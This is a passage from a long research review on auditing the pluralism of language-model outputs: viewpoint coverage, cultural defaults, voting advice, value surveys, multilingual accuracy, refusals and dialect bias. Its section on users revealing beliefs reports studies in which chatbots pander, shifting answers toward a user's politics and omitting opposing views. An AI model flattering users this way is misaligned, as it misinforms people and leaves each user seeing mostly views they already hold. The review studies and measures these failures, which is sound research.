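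In published reviews of the paper, one reviewer also pointed out that part of the test pools several answers to the same prompt, while a user normally sees one. Another noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the views its collection method uncovers. OvertonBench has the same limitation, since all its participants were English speakers in the United States.

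### Present, but rarer than among people

A view can appear in a model's output and still be much less common there than among people. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) examined this with book reviews in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*. They took 1,500 human reviews of each book from a Goodreads collection that ends in 2017 and so contains no text from modern chatbots. Five models, including GPT-4.1 mini and a small version of Gemini 2.5, wrote reviews of the same books.

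The researchers split the reviews into sentences and used embeddings to group those that made similar points, calling each group an aspect. A review's perspective is the mix of aspects it contains. For example, a review split evenly between the plot and the main character has a different perspective from one entirely about the author's politics. The researchers used software to derive the aspects from 1,000 human reviews of each book and kept the other 500 to compare with the models. The main measures were the share of aspects that appeared and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the human and model distributions.

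Some combinations of model and prompt came close to covering the full range of perspectives, but the rarer ones remained disproportionately uncommon. Measuring only coverage can hide this. Suppose a criticism appears in 5% of human reviews and 1% of a model's. An auditor who checks 100 of the model's reviews has a 63% chance of finding the criticism at least once and recording it as covered. Someone who reads ten reviews has a 40% chance of seeing it if people wrote them, but only a 10% chance if the model did.

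Majer and colleagues also gave the models personas, which made GPT-4.1 mini's reviews less repetitive. The results concern what models write when they imitate readers, so they are better evidence about distributional pluralism than about how an assistant explains a dispute. An aspect also isn't always an opinion, since two reviewers may both discuss the ending of a novel, one with admiration and the other with contempt.

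### When the user reveals a belief

The results so far are for anonymous users. Real users often reveal what they think, and language models tend to adapt to it, which researchers call sycophancy. Mundada and colleagues found that when the user's belief was known, the models left out opposing views, which reduced coverage. The models also became worse at judging which opinions were popular. On the personal disputes, GPT-4.1 correctly picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time without a stated belief and 71.2% with one.

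*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can be pluralistic across a population while agreeing with each person individually. Auditors could then give a good score to a model that shows members of a minority their own view but might never show it to anyone else.

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok in longer conversations. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played five kinds of American, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. It played each one in three tones (confrontational, curious and sympathetic), and the researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times. The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology outright. They tried to persuade the chatbot and ended the conversation when they judged that they had succeeded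 or never would.

*AI Pandering* reports in its abstract that chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to people with different politics. The effect was strongest for the most extreme users.

After each conversation, the researchers asked the same factual questions. When asked "Did many illegal immigrants vote in the 2020 US presidential election?", ChatGPT gave a clear no in more than 85% of its answers to centrist and liberal users, and in roughly 60% to 70% of its answers to the most conservative users. The softer answers usually acknowledged "concerns" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence, so the tone changed more than the substance. Answers about the main cause of global warming hardly varied with the user's politics, and ChatGPT rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than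 good almost every time.

The simulated users might have changed their minds, which would make the chatbots look more agreeable than they were. Bisbee and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4o read the conversations. The confrontational users almost never gave way, yet the chatbots agreed with them most. The researchers consider their estimates a ceiling, because their simulated users expressed political identities more clearly and consistently than most people do. The instruction to win the argument may add to the effect, since some of the chatbots' movement could be a response to persistent pressure, which a user who mentions their politics in passing wouldn't apply.

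A chatbot that behaves like this may express many views across all its conversations, but each user sees only a few of them, mostly ones they already hold. Recommender researchers would call this high fragmentation. It is the opposite of the uniformity that Jiang and colleagues reported, but an assistant could have both faults if it gave the same answer to users it knew nothing about and changed it only for people who argued.

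Sycophancy may also affect audits in which the user reveals nothing. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three political questionnaires and varied what the prompts revealed about the person asking. The answers shifted strongly when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard tests of political bias partly measure how models adapt their answers to the kind of person they assume is running the test.

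### Voting advice

An auditor can compare a chatbot's voting advice with the parties' stated positions, a clearer baseline than most political questions have. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat) with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. It gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, according to Euronews (2025).

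Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. The release names ten parties. With equal numbers of profiles for at least ten parties, any two of them should together come first in no more than 20% of cases.

The chatbots almost never ranked some parties first, even when a profile exactly matched those parties' positions. These parties included the farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the orthodox Protestant SGP, and DENK, which draws much of its support from Dutch people of Turkish and Moroccan descent. The chatbots may well have been able to describe these parties' policies if a user had named them, even though the parties' views had little effect on the advice.

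Demand for election advice from AI is limited but higher among the young. The University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for this, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. The problem isn't confined to the Netherlands. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a press release about a Danish analysis, says that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask how to vote.

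The Dutch figures also show that a test of left–right balance can overlook minority viewpoints. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV received 30% of first places and GroenLinks-PvdA 25%, with right-wing preferences drawn towards the PVV and left-wing preferences towards GroenLinks-PvdA. An auditor who compared only those two shares would find the chatbots fairly even-handed, even though they almost never told voters whose views matched DENK or the SGP about the match.

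## Whether cultures are represented, and in whose terms

Unlike political parties, which publish their positions, cultures have no official list of what belongs to them. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) divides culture into what people make (food, clothes, art), what they do (rituals, festivals, sport), and what they know and value (beliefs, norms, shared history). Auditors can't cover all of this, so most studies use a stand-in, such as a country, a language or the average answer to a survey.

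### Countries, languages and survey averages as stand-ins

These stand-ins work best for people who live in a state of their own, speak its main language and agree with most of their neighbours. They work less well for others:

| Stand-in | A diaspora: Korean speakers in Los Angeles | An indigenous people: the Sámi of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia | A religious minority within one state |
|---|---|---|---|
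| Country | Count only as Americans | Become a small part of four countries | Counts as part of the majority |
| Language | Count as if they lived in Korea | Disappear when they write in Norwegian or Swedish | Disappears if it shares the majority's language |
| Survey average | Too few to change the American average | Too few to change any of the four averages | Changes the average slightly, but nobody can see how |

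Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, counted which countries assistants mention in 24 languages. When a question is in Basque, their method treats both Spain and France as the user's own country, so an answer about flamenco in Seville counts the same as one about Basque customs. They acknowledge that using countries this way may oversimplify cultures.

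A language is rarely spoken in only one place. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues note in *Location Not Found* (2026) that French is an official language of 29 countries. Yet when a model answers a question in Korean about "my international phone code" with both the Korean and American codes, they treat the American code as a sign of American bias. For a Korean speaker in Los Angeles, the American code is the right answer.

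An average can hide a minority. Suppose 95% of a country's people rate the importance of religion at 3 out of 10, and a devout 5% rate it at 9. The average is 3.3, so an assistant that assumes everyone would answer 3 looks accurate. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered roughly 7 out of 10 for nearly all of 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States. The real averages were 6.4 in Slovakia, 6.7 in the United States and 2.8 in China, so giving nearly the same answer for everyone looked like cultural understanding in the first two countries.

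The survey itself may also distort the results. Several studies have found that models' answers to questions about values are closest to those of Western populations, and many people attribute this to the training data. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reproduced the finding but questions that explanation, because AceGPT-7B, a model with extra training on Arabic text, did not move towards Arab values. The paper concludes that the result mainly reflects the method, which reduces answers to ten English questions to a point on a two-dimensional map. One small model is weak evidence, but the conclusion is consistent with the instability that Khan and colleagues found in models' survey answers.

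### Knowledge, values and unprompted mention

Studies of culture measure at least three different things: whether an assistant gets facts about a culture right, whether its answers match the values of that culture's members, and whether it mentions the culture unprompted. An assistant that answers every exam question about Ethiopian food correctly might still advise an Ethiopian user on marriage as a typical American would, and never suggest an Ethiopian dish to someone who asks for dinner ideas.

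Most benchmarks test what models know about cultures. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues summarise several, including CulturalBench, which has multiple-choice questions about 45 regions. In 2025, models scored far below people on it, especially for under-represented regions. Such questions usually name the culture, so they can't show which one a model would default to when none is named. Mor-Lan and colleagues describe this as the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do.

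### What assistants mention when nobody names a country

To study which countries models mention unprompted, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to help write 1,320 questions that name no country, 20 on each of 66 subjects, from folklore and funerals to commodity markets. Examples include "What traditional dances exist?" and "What is the role of neighbors?" The researchers translated the questions into 24 languages and put them to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2, all since overtaken by newer models. They left the location blank in each prompt and told the model to choose a place itself and answer briefly. An LLM judge then listed up to five countries for each answer. People checked 264 answers, in only four of the languages, and found the judge was right for 98% of them.

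The language of the question had the largest effect. Countries where that language is official made up 43% of references for Command R and 78% for GPT-4o mini, with the other models in between. The share also varied by language, from 31% for English to 83% for Assamese.

When models chose a country that didn't match the language, they most often chose Japan (about 13,300 times across all models and languages) or the United States (9,500). India and China followed with about 3,900 each. These totals leave out answers in each country's own languages, which lowers India's count most, because Hindi, Bengali, Assamese and English all count as Indian. Five models named Japan more often than the United States, two did the reverse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named them equally often. Even in English, the models named Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 answers and the United States 2,028 times. Japan was less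 dominant on politics and history.

The models named a wider range of places in languages with more text on the web, averaging 157 countries and regions in English, 68 in Basque and 38 in Amharic. Most of the Amharic answers were about Ethiopia, which Amharic speakers may welcome, but they covered less of the rest of the world than the English answers to the same questions.

To find out where the preference for Japan begins, the researchers compared eight open base models with their tuned versions, in English only:

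| Average per model, 1,320 questions | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| References to Japan | 148 | 341 |
| References to the United States | 299 | 343 |
| References to India | 146 | 92 |
| References to Russia | 26 | 3 |
| Answers with no identifiable place | 243 | 13 |
| Different places named | 116 | 149 |
| Normalised entropy (1 = perfectly even) | 0.73 | 0.65 |

On average, tuning increased the models' preference for Japan but not for the United States, although the researchers conclude that it pulls models towards both. The base models failed to name a usable place much more often than the tuned models. When those failed answers are excluded, references to Japan rose from about 14 to 26 per 100 with tuning, while those to the United States fell slightly, from 28 to 26.

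Tuned models named more places but spread their answers less evenly. The drop in entropy overstates the loss of diversity, because researchers usually normalise entropy by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of places, and that number rose. If they did so here, the effective number of places (Hill-Shannon diversity) fell from about 32 to 27 on average, but rose for both Gemma models.

Intermediate versions of the Olmo models show that most of the growth in mentions of Japan came with instruction tuning. In Olmo 3 7B, mentions rose from 35 before tuning to 395 after instruction tuning and 478 in the final version. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2, they rose from 61 to 361, then fell to 221. Nobody has yet shown which training examples are responsible. The base models needed a different prompt, with sample answers, but the preference for Japan and the United States largely remained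 when the researchers gave that prompt to tuned models.

The instruction to choose a place probably matters more. Asking a model to pick any country is like asking it for a random number, a request GPT-4o usually answered with 42. People who ask about family life rarely add "choose yourself the place", so the counts don't show how often Japan appears in ordinary conversations.

Other ways of asking produce other favourites. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models had to choose among 12 cultures without knowing anything about the user. The United Kingdom and the United States together received about 35% of the choices, twice their equal share. Mor-Lan and colleagues gave 32 models no instruction at all. They asked 44 factual questions in 12 languages, such as "Who was the first president?", whose answers depend on the country. Their measure of American bias is

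B = (share of responses that contain the American answer) − (share expected from the correct local answers)

The second term allows for coincidences, such as the legal drinking age being 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. In languages other than English, 50% of responses gave the American answer, compared with an expected 26%, so B was 0.24.

In most of these cases, the user still got a local answer. The models added an unnecessary American answer to a correct local one in 17.5% of responses, and gave only the American answer in 6.5%. When asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, for instance, one model gave the date of the American constitution.

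Countries that share a language also fared unequally. In Spanish, the models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. Population explained about 41% of the variation among countries.

Tuning raised the American bias but reduced the inequality among countries that share a language. Tuned models tended to list several countries' answers. This helped smaller countries, but the lists usually included the American answer too. An auditor who measured only one of these biases would have reached a misleading conclusion about tuning.

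### Matching values while losing differences

A model can mention a culture often without reflecting its values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' answers to personal dilemmas with responses from ten countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. On average, the models' answers were more individualist than the survey responses, and the gap for Nigeria was more than twice the average. Japan was the only country for which the models' answers were more collectivist than the survey responses, matching a traditional stereotype better than what Japanese people now say. One weakness of the comparison is that people who value family duty may still want a friend to tell them to follow their own wishes.

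Developers can train models on survey answers to bring the models' answers closer to a population's. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested what else this training changes. They had six small open models answer 31 questions from the World Values Survey as individual respondents, 80 from each of 14 countries, each described by country, region, age, sex, education, class and marital status. They then trained the models on the answers of 20 other people per country and tested them again.

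Both of their scores depend on the similarity between two answers. If the k options form a scale, the similarity of answers a and b is

s = 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1)

For other questions, the similarity s is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Alignment is the average s between the model's answer as a persona and the real person's answer. Diversity is the average of 1 − s for pairs of personas from different countries. Both are multiplied by 100, so they range from 0 to 100.

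An example shows how one can rise while the other falls. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 60% in another answer yes to a yes-or-no question. The first model in the table matches each country's proportions of yes and no answers but can't predict which people would say yes, while the second model always answers yes.

| Model | Alignment, first country | Alignment, second country | Average alignment | Diversity |
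|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right proportions, assigned at random | 58 | 52 | 55 | 46 |
| Always yes | 70 | 60 | 65 | 0 |

The second model scores higher on alignment for both countries because it always gives the majority answer. Its outputs never include the views of the 30% or 40% who disagree.

The real models moved in the same direction. Training raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 for every model, while the real respondents scored 37.9. In the most extreme case, a Gemma 2 model trained without American and Australian respondents gained 2.2 points of alignment, but its diversity fell to 0.5, which means it gave almost the same answer for everyone.

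The trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7 different options per question, compared with 3.6 among people. They didn't always choose the answer most people gave. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all of the models chose "do not trust very much" every time, whereas 53.8% of people answered "trust somewhat".

Two features of the test make the loss of cultural difference harder to judge. The diversity score mixes differences between countries with disagreement inside them. If 60% of people said yes in both countries in the example, the score would still be 48, even though the countries didn't differ. The researchers also ran the models at temperature zero, which would hide the correct proportions even if a model had learned them. The untrained models varied more at the same setting, so temperature doesn't explain the whole drop.

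Zhang and colleagues also looked at the group of Nigerians whom the models matched worst. They warn that training harms such minorities, but the results depend on which countries' respondents are in the training data. After training on all 14 countries, alignment with this group rose for three models and fell for three, most sharply for Qwen 2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. After training without the American and Australian respondents, alignment fell for all six. A better national average therefore doesn't guarantee better alignment with a minority within the country.

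### Cultural signs in stories

Surveys and direct questions reveal little about the settings, names and customs in a model's stories. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. Some were short sentence completions about 18 occupations, and the rest were stories and news items about people in those jobs. Software searched the stories and news items for cultural markers, such as place names, dishes, festivals, religious buildings and mythical creatures, and found them in only 6.6%.

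An LLM judge rated how relevant each marker was to English-, French- and Chinese-speaking settings on a 1-to-7 scale. In both stories and news, markers scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the setting that matched the request's language than for the other two. On its own, this would suggest that the models adapt well to each culture.

The researchers then tested how much of the difference came from wording and names. They trained a simple classifier to guess which language a marker came from, and repeated the test after removing clues:

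| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original marker | 99.1% |
| Its English translation | 72.1% |
| The translation with names masked | 55.8% |
| Guessing at random | 33.3% |

After translation and masking, about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing remained. An auditor who found a Monsieur Léon in French stories and a Grandma Li in Chinese ones might therefore mistake different names for deeper cultural differences. But masking probably removes some real cultural content too. If the marker is "Beijing", masking it leaves the classifier nothing to use, even though a story's setting is part of its cultural content.

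Human raters checked part of the work and endorsed 80% of the software's decisions about what to include as a marker. They agreed less about relevance, with ratings within two points of the judge's on a seven-point scale in 64% of comparisons, which is loose agreement. When the researchers kept only the 54 markers on which human raters largely agreed with one another, the judge still gave the highest score to the expected setting for 78%. The raters saw only markers that the software had found, so the number it missed is unknown, and the true share of stories with cultural content could be well above 6.6%.

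Feng and colleagues describe their three settings as linked to languages rather than cultures, because speakers of one language differ among themselves. A story written in French and set in Dakar could contain many cultural details that have little to do with France. The language of a request can also change more than the setting. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that when small and medium-sized open models were asked the same open questions in different languages, their answers differed in both quality and cultural context.

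### A framework for cultural intelligence

Dev and colleagues at Google propose a framework that separates the abilities these studies test piecemeal. A system should first notice whether a request depends on culture (sensing), as a question about a typical breakfast does but one about the boiling point of water doesn't. The system should then work out which culture is relevant (scoping) and give a good answer (fluency). They divide fluency into three parts. The table applies the framework to a user who asks what to bring to a funeral.

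| Ability | How an assistant could fail | Closest test in this section |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | It assumes that customs are the same everywhere | None |
| Scoping | It assumes that the funeral is in the United States | Mor-Lan and colleagues |
| Fluency: accurate and broad knowledge | It recommends a gift that would cause offence | Knowledge benchmarks |
| Fluency: variety within a culture | It describes one custom for all Indians | Zhang and colleagues, in part |
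| Fluency: suitable tone and manners | It gives correct advice in a cheerful tone | None |

Separate scores would help a developer decide what to fix. An assistant that chooses the wrong country needs to ask a question or use context better, while one that chooses correctly but knows only stereotypes needs better material about that country. Under the framework, when a request gives no clues about which country is meant, the assistant should acknowledge the ambiguity instead of defaulting to a Western answer. By that standard, a model that picks Japan without being told to choose a place would also fail.

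Clues to a user's culture can conflict, as when someone with an American internet address writes "flat" instead of "apartment". Dev and colleagues want systems to estimate how confident they are in such cases. This could help people in diasporas, whose language and location often point to different cultures, but it could also encourage assistants to guess someone's background from a name or dialect and then stereotype them.

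The framework doesn't solve the problem of how to define a culture. The researchers developed its list of cultural topics mainly with geographic cultures in mind, and expect it to work for religious and linguistic groups too. Someone would still have to decide which customs belong on the list for Indian funerals, and whether Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, have a say.

### What experts found in 15 countries

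One way to set a standard is to ask specialists in each country. Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, chose two sensitive topics in each of 15 countries, such as caste in India and Indigenous land rights in Canada. For each topic, local or subject experts wrote or checked a one-paragraph reference text. In 2025, experts who had not worked on these texts used them as a guide when scoring eight free chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The prompts were short and neutral, in English and local languages.

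The experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. Balance measures whether the answer includes the relevant sides and treats them fairly, so it is the most useful score for judging how answers treat minority views. Average tone scores were at least 4.00 in every country, but average balance scores were only 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in India and France. The overall score is the average of all four, so it can hide a low balance score. An answer that scored 2 for balance and 5 for everything else would still get 4.25 overall.

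On minority questions, the chatbots usually recognised the subject but often lost the details that show who is in dispute with whom:

- In Canada, they correctly mentioned treaties, residential schools and conflicts over resources. They varied in whether they named particular First Nations, recent court cases or campaigns for the return of land.
- In India, they acknowledged caste discrimination and violence, but differed in how clearly they named the parties and communities involved.
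- On West Papua, a region of Indonesia with an independence movement, they often wrote of "long-standing tensions" without fully conveying the allegations of abuse by security forces.
- In Peru, they tended to mention the country's many ethnic groups and the marginalisation of Indigenous communities, yet Peru had the lowest balance score of all.

LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt were an exception. Several chatbots described police raids, online entrapment and forced medical examinations in detail. Dragomir and colleagues attribute this to decades of reporting by human rights groups and international media, whereas much of the evidence on West Papua is in local and specialist sources. If they are right, whether a minority appears in the answers depends less on how badly it is treated than on whether outsiders have written about it. A government that keeps reporters out of a region could then also keep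 the complaints of people there out of assistants' answers.

Small differences between countries may not mean much, since a stricter group of experts could account for part of a half-point gap. The experts also aren't necessarily members of the groups they write about, and the scoring rules favour restrained, institutional language. For example, some Papuans call Indonesian rule an occupation, and an answer that used their word would probably lose points for neutrality, even if they considered it the only accurate one.

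## Languages, dialects and styles of writing

"Linguistic diversity" can refer to at least four properties of an assistant, and each needs its own measure.

| Question | Measure | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant work in a language? | Gap in accuracy on the same questions in different languages | It misreads a medical question in Zulu |
| Do speakers of every language get the same substance? | Overlap of claims, verdicts and refusals between languages | It refuses a question in English but answers it in Greek |
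| Does it accept and produce dialects? | Paired prompts that differ only in dialect | It thinks less of a writer who uses African American English |
| Is its own prose varied? | Variety of words, sentence structures and meanings | It gives every story the same opening |

### Accuracy in different languages

Models tend to do worst in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to learn from. *HealMed* (2026) tests this with 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages. Software translated the English originals, and two medical experts fluent in both languages checked and corrected every translation. The researchers gave 14 models questions with fixed answers and 10 models open-ended questions, and an LLM judge scored the open-ended answers from 1 to 5.

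| Language | Average loss of accuracy compared with English | Open-ended answers scoring below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1 to 6.5 points | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 points | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 points | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 points | 59.7% |

The models behind these averages differ widely. For the five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu was only 1.9 to 5.5 points below accuracy in the other six languages. This gap was 9.7 points for Gemma 3 and 26.8 points for Qwen 2.5, although both open models were right about 65% of the time overall. Extra medical training didn't solve the problem, since the three specialised medical models had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points. The drop in accuracy is therefore much smaller for people who use the leading products than the table's averages,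 but it could be larger for a clinic that runs an open model on its own computers.

Other tests also show gaps, even in strong models. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages on one group of tasks, which increased its shortfall from a perfect 100 by half. *XLGoBench* (2026) uses algorithmic puzzles of adjustable difficulty. Models scored close to 100% in every language on easy puzzles, but gaps appeared at intermediate difficulty and were largest in Tamil and Telugu. An audit that uses only easy questions could therefore miss these gaps.

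Models can score lower on tests that require them to write in a language than on multiple-choice questions, which require only that they understand it. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) has models translate texts through other languages and back, then scores the quality of the result. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 for well-resourced languages and 75.4 for African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. Developers acknowledge the problem in general terms, as Anthropic does in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1: "Output quality varies by language."

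Translation errors can distort the measurement. *HealMed* compared raw machine translations with corrected ones and found that accuracy differed by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, after allowing for chance variation in English. These shifts are about as large as the whole gap for the leading models. On open-ended questions, the LLM judge usually gave higher scores with the uncorrected translations, perhaps because of a bias toward literal wording. Even a perfect translation of an English exam omits questions that Zulu speakers would ask but English speakers wouldn't.

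### Whether speakers get the same substance

An assistant can be fluent in two languages and still tell their speakers different things. To measure this, an auditor can extract the set of claims made in each language, A and B, and calculate their overlap:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an assistant makes ten claims about a land dispute in Spanish and six in Quechua, and four of these are the same. That makes 12 different claims, so J is 4/12, or 0.33. It also helps to report the overlap in each direction: Quechua speakers receive 40% of the Spanish claims, and Spanish speakers receive 67% of the Quechua ones. Answers also vary by chance within a language, so the auditor needs to compare J with the overlap between two batches of Spanish answers. If that overlap is only 0.5, much of the difference between the Spanish and Quechua answers may be due to chance.

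Some answers should differ between languages, because the language of a question often suggests the user's country. Swiss referendums avoid this problem because citizens vote on the same proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and the government publishes official explanations in all four. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine models the official summaries of 48 federal votes and told them to answer yes or no.

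GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. It refused 42% of the Romansh questions, leaving about 28 answers, but even if every refusal counted as a no, its yes rate in Romansh would be about 48%.

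A model that nearly always gives the same answer can score high on consistency by chance. Grok 4.20 was consistent on 83% of votes, but it voted yes on only 6% to 17% of proposals, depending on the language. At those rates, four unrelated sets of answers would agree about 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 voted yes on nearly half the proposals, so chance agreement would be about 13%, and its 98% consistency is much further above chance than Grok's.

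The models' shifts between German and French didn't match the differences between German- and French-speaking voters. The shifts probably reflect uneven handling of the languages rather than knowledge of local opinion, although Barmettler's test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a moderate relationship. Like other forced-choice tests, it doesn't show which arguments a Romansh speaker would see in an ordinary answer.

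### Refusals in different languages

In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots refused questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. The team included researchers from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. For the largest test, they wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about each election. They translated the questions into nine other languages, had native speakers check the translations, and put each question to Microsoft's Copilot twice. They recorded "moderation" when a standard refusal message replaced the answer.

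Copilot refused 93% of the English questions about the European election but only 23% of the Greek ones. For the US election, the rates ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. The number of speakers doesn't fully explain these differences. German has more native speakers than any other EU language, yet Copilot refused fewer questions in German than in Polish. On 20 closely matched questions in Dutch, Copilot refused 45% of the versions about the United States but only 25% of those about the EU, the speakers' own election.

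Whether speakers of smaller languages were worse off depends on the purpose of the refusals. Stanusch and colleagues regard them as protection, because chatbots had given false information about elections and helped to write propaganda. On that view, Greek speakers were less safe than English speakers. But they were also more likely to get an answer, which benefits them if the answer is correct. Judging who was worse off therefore requires checking the accuracy of the answers in each language as well as the refusal rates.

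Three months later, the researchers repeated 50 of the questions in four languages. Copilot's refusal rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was now roughly 30% in all four languages. Measuring only the gap between languages would have shown a large improvement, but the gap had shrunk because Microsoft removed most of the protection that English speakers had. In a smaller test in five languages, Gemini answered only 2% of the election questions, while ChatGPT blocked very few.

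Other audits have found more refusals in the smaller language, or in the language of the country concerned. In the *HealMed* tests, GPT-4o refused no medical questions in English but 2% (eight of 400) in Zulu. Barmettler cites research in which Google's former chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. In Barmettler's own test, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the German summaries and 54% of the Romansh ones. The rate fell to 13% when it received the full official booklet. Auditors should therefore vary the amount of context as well as the language. They should also count evasive answers, as *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* did.

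### Dialects

Sociolinguists use matched-guise tests to study attitudes to dialects. Listeners hear recordings in different dialects or languages, often made by the same speaker, and judge what kind of person is talking. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers adapted these tests for language models. They give the model pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and ask it to describe each writer.

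Hofmann and colleagues used this method in 2024. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models they tested expressed relatively positive stereotypes of African Americans when a prompt named the group, but made negative judgements when dialect was the only clue to the writer's race. Tests that only named groups would have missed this. The newer side-by-side study also reports that bias increases when a model sees both versions together, which could matter to an employer who asks an assistant to compare two job applications.

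*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six models would label the sentiment of posts in African American English differently from Standard English versions of the same posts. Translation can alter a post's meaning, so the researchers also translated the standard versions back into African American English and looked only at posts for which a model gave both African American English versions the same label. The models still labelled the Standard English version differently in 13% to 48% of these cases, depending on the model. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because a change of dialect can change a post's tone. Ratings from people who speak both dialects would help to show how many are.

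The bias may begin with the choice of training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites findings that automated quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major data sets. Preference training can add to this bias, because it often uses a reward model, trained on raters' preferences, to score the assistant's answers. Mire and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often scored text in African American English lower than equivalent standard text. The models were also, on average, about 4% less accurate at predicting people's preferences between answers in African American English. Training an assistant with such a reward model would probably push it towards standard English.

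Most of these tests ask a model to judge a writer or a text. An auditor could test how an assistant answers dialect speakers by asking it the same questions in both dialects and comparing the claims, length and tone of the answers. Testing how well it writes in a dialect requires a separate method, such as asking it to correct the spelling of a story written in dialect and counting how many dialect features remain. Many speakers may want an assistant to understand them without imitating them, so more dialect isn't always better.

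### Variety in written style

Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, separate three kinds of variety within one language:

- Lexical diversity is the number of different words and phrases divided by the total number. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, which gives 0.8. All its two-word and three-word sequences are different, so each of those scores 1, and the average is 0.93. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so Guo and colleagues compare samples of equal size.
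- Syntactic diversity is the average difference between sentence structures. Software draws a tree of the grammatical links in each sentence and compares the trees.
- Semantic diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of sentences, a type of measure with the weaknesses that Su and colleagues identified.

Guo and colleagues collected one answer to each of many prompts, so an assistant could do well on their test and still write almost the same story every time it received the same prompt.

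*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares models with human writers, which many studies do not do. Six models wrote mathematics problems and feedback on students' essays. Self-BLEU, a measure of how much wording a set of texts shares, was 73% to 136% higher for the models' problems than for people's, and 45% to 98% higher for the models' feedback.

Assistants may also make people's own writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people who wrote with a model produced more similar essays, and ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike.

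The largest study of this effect is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It reports three studies of more than 880,000 texts. The researchers gave each text a complexity score based on five features, such as the proportion of different words and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then measured the variance of the scores, which shows how much the texts differ from one another.

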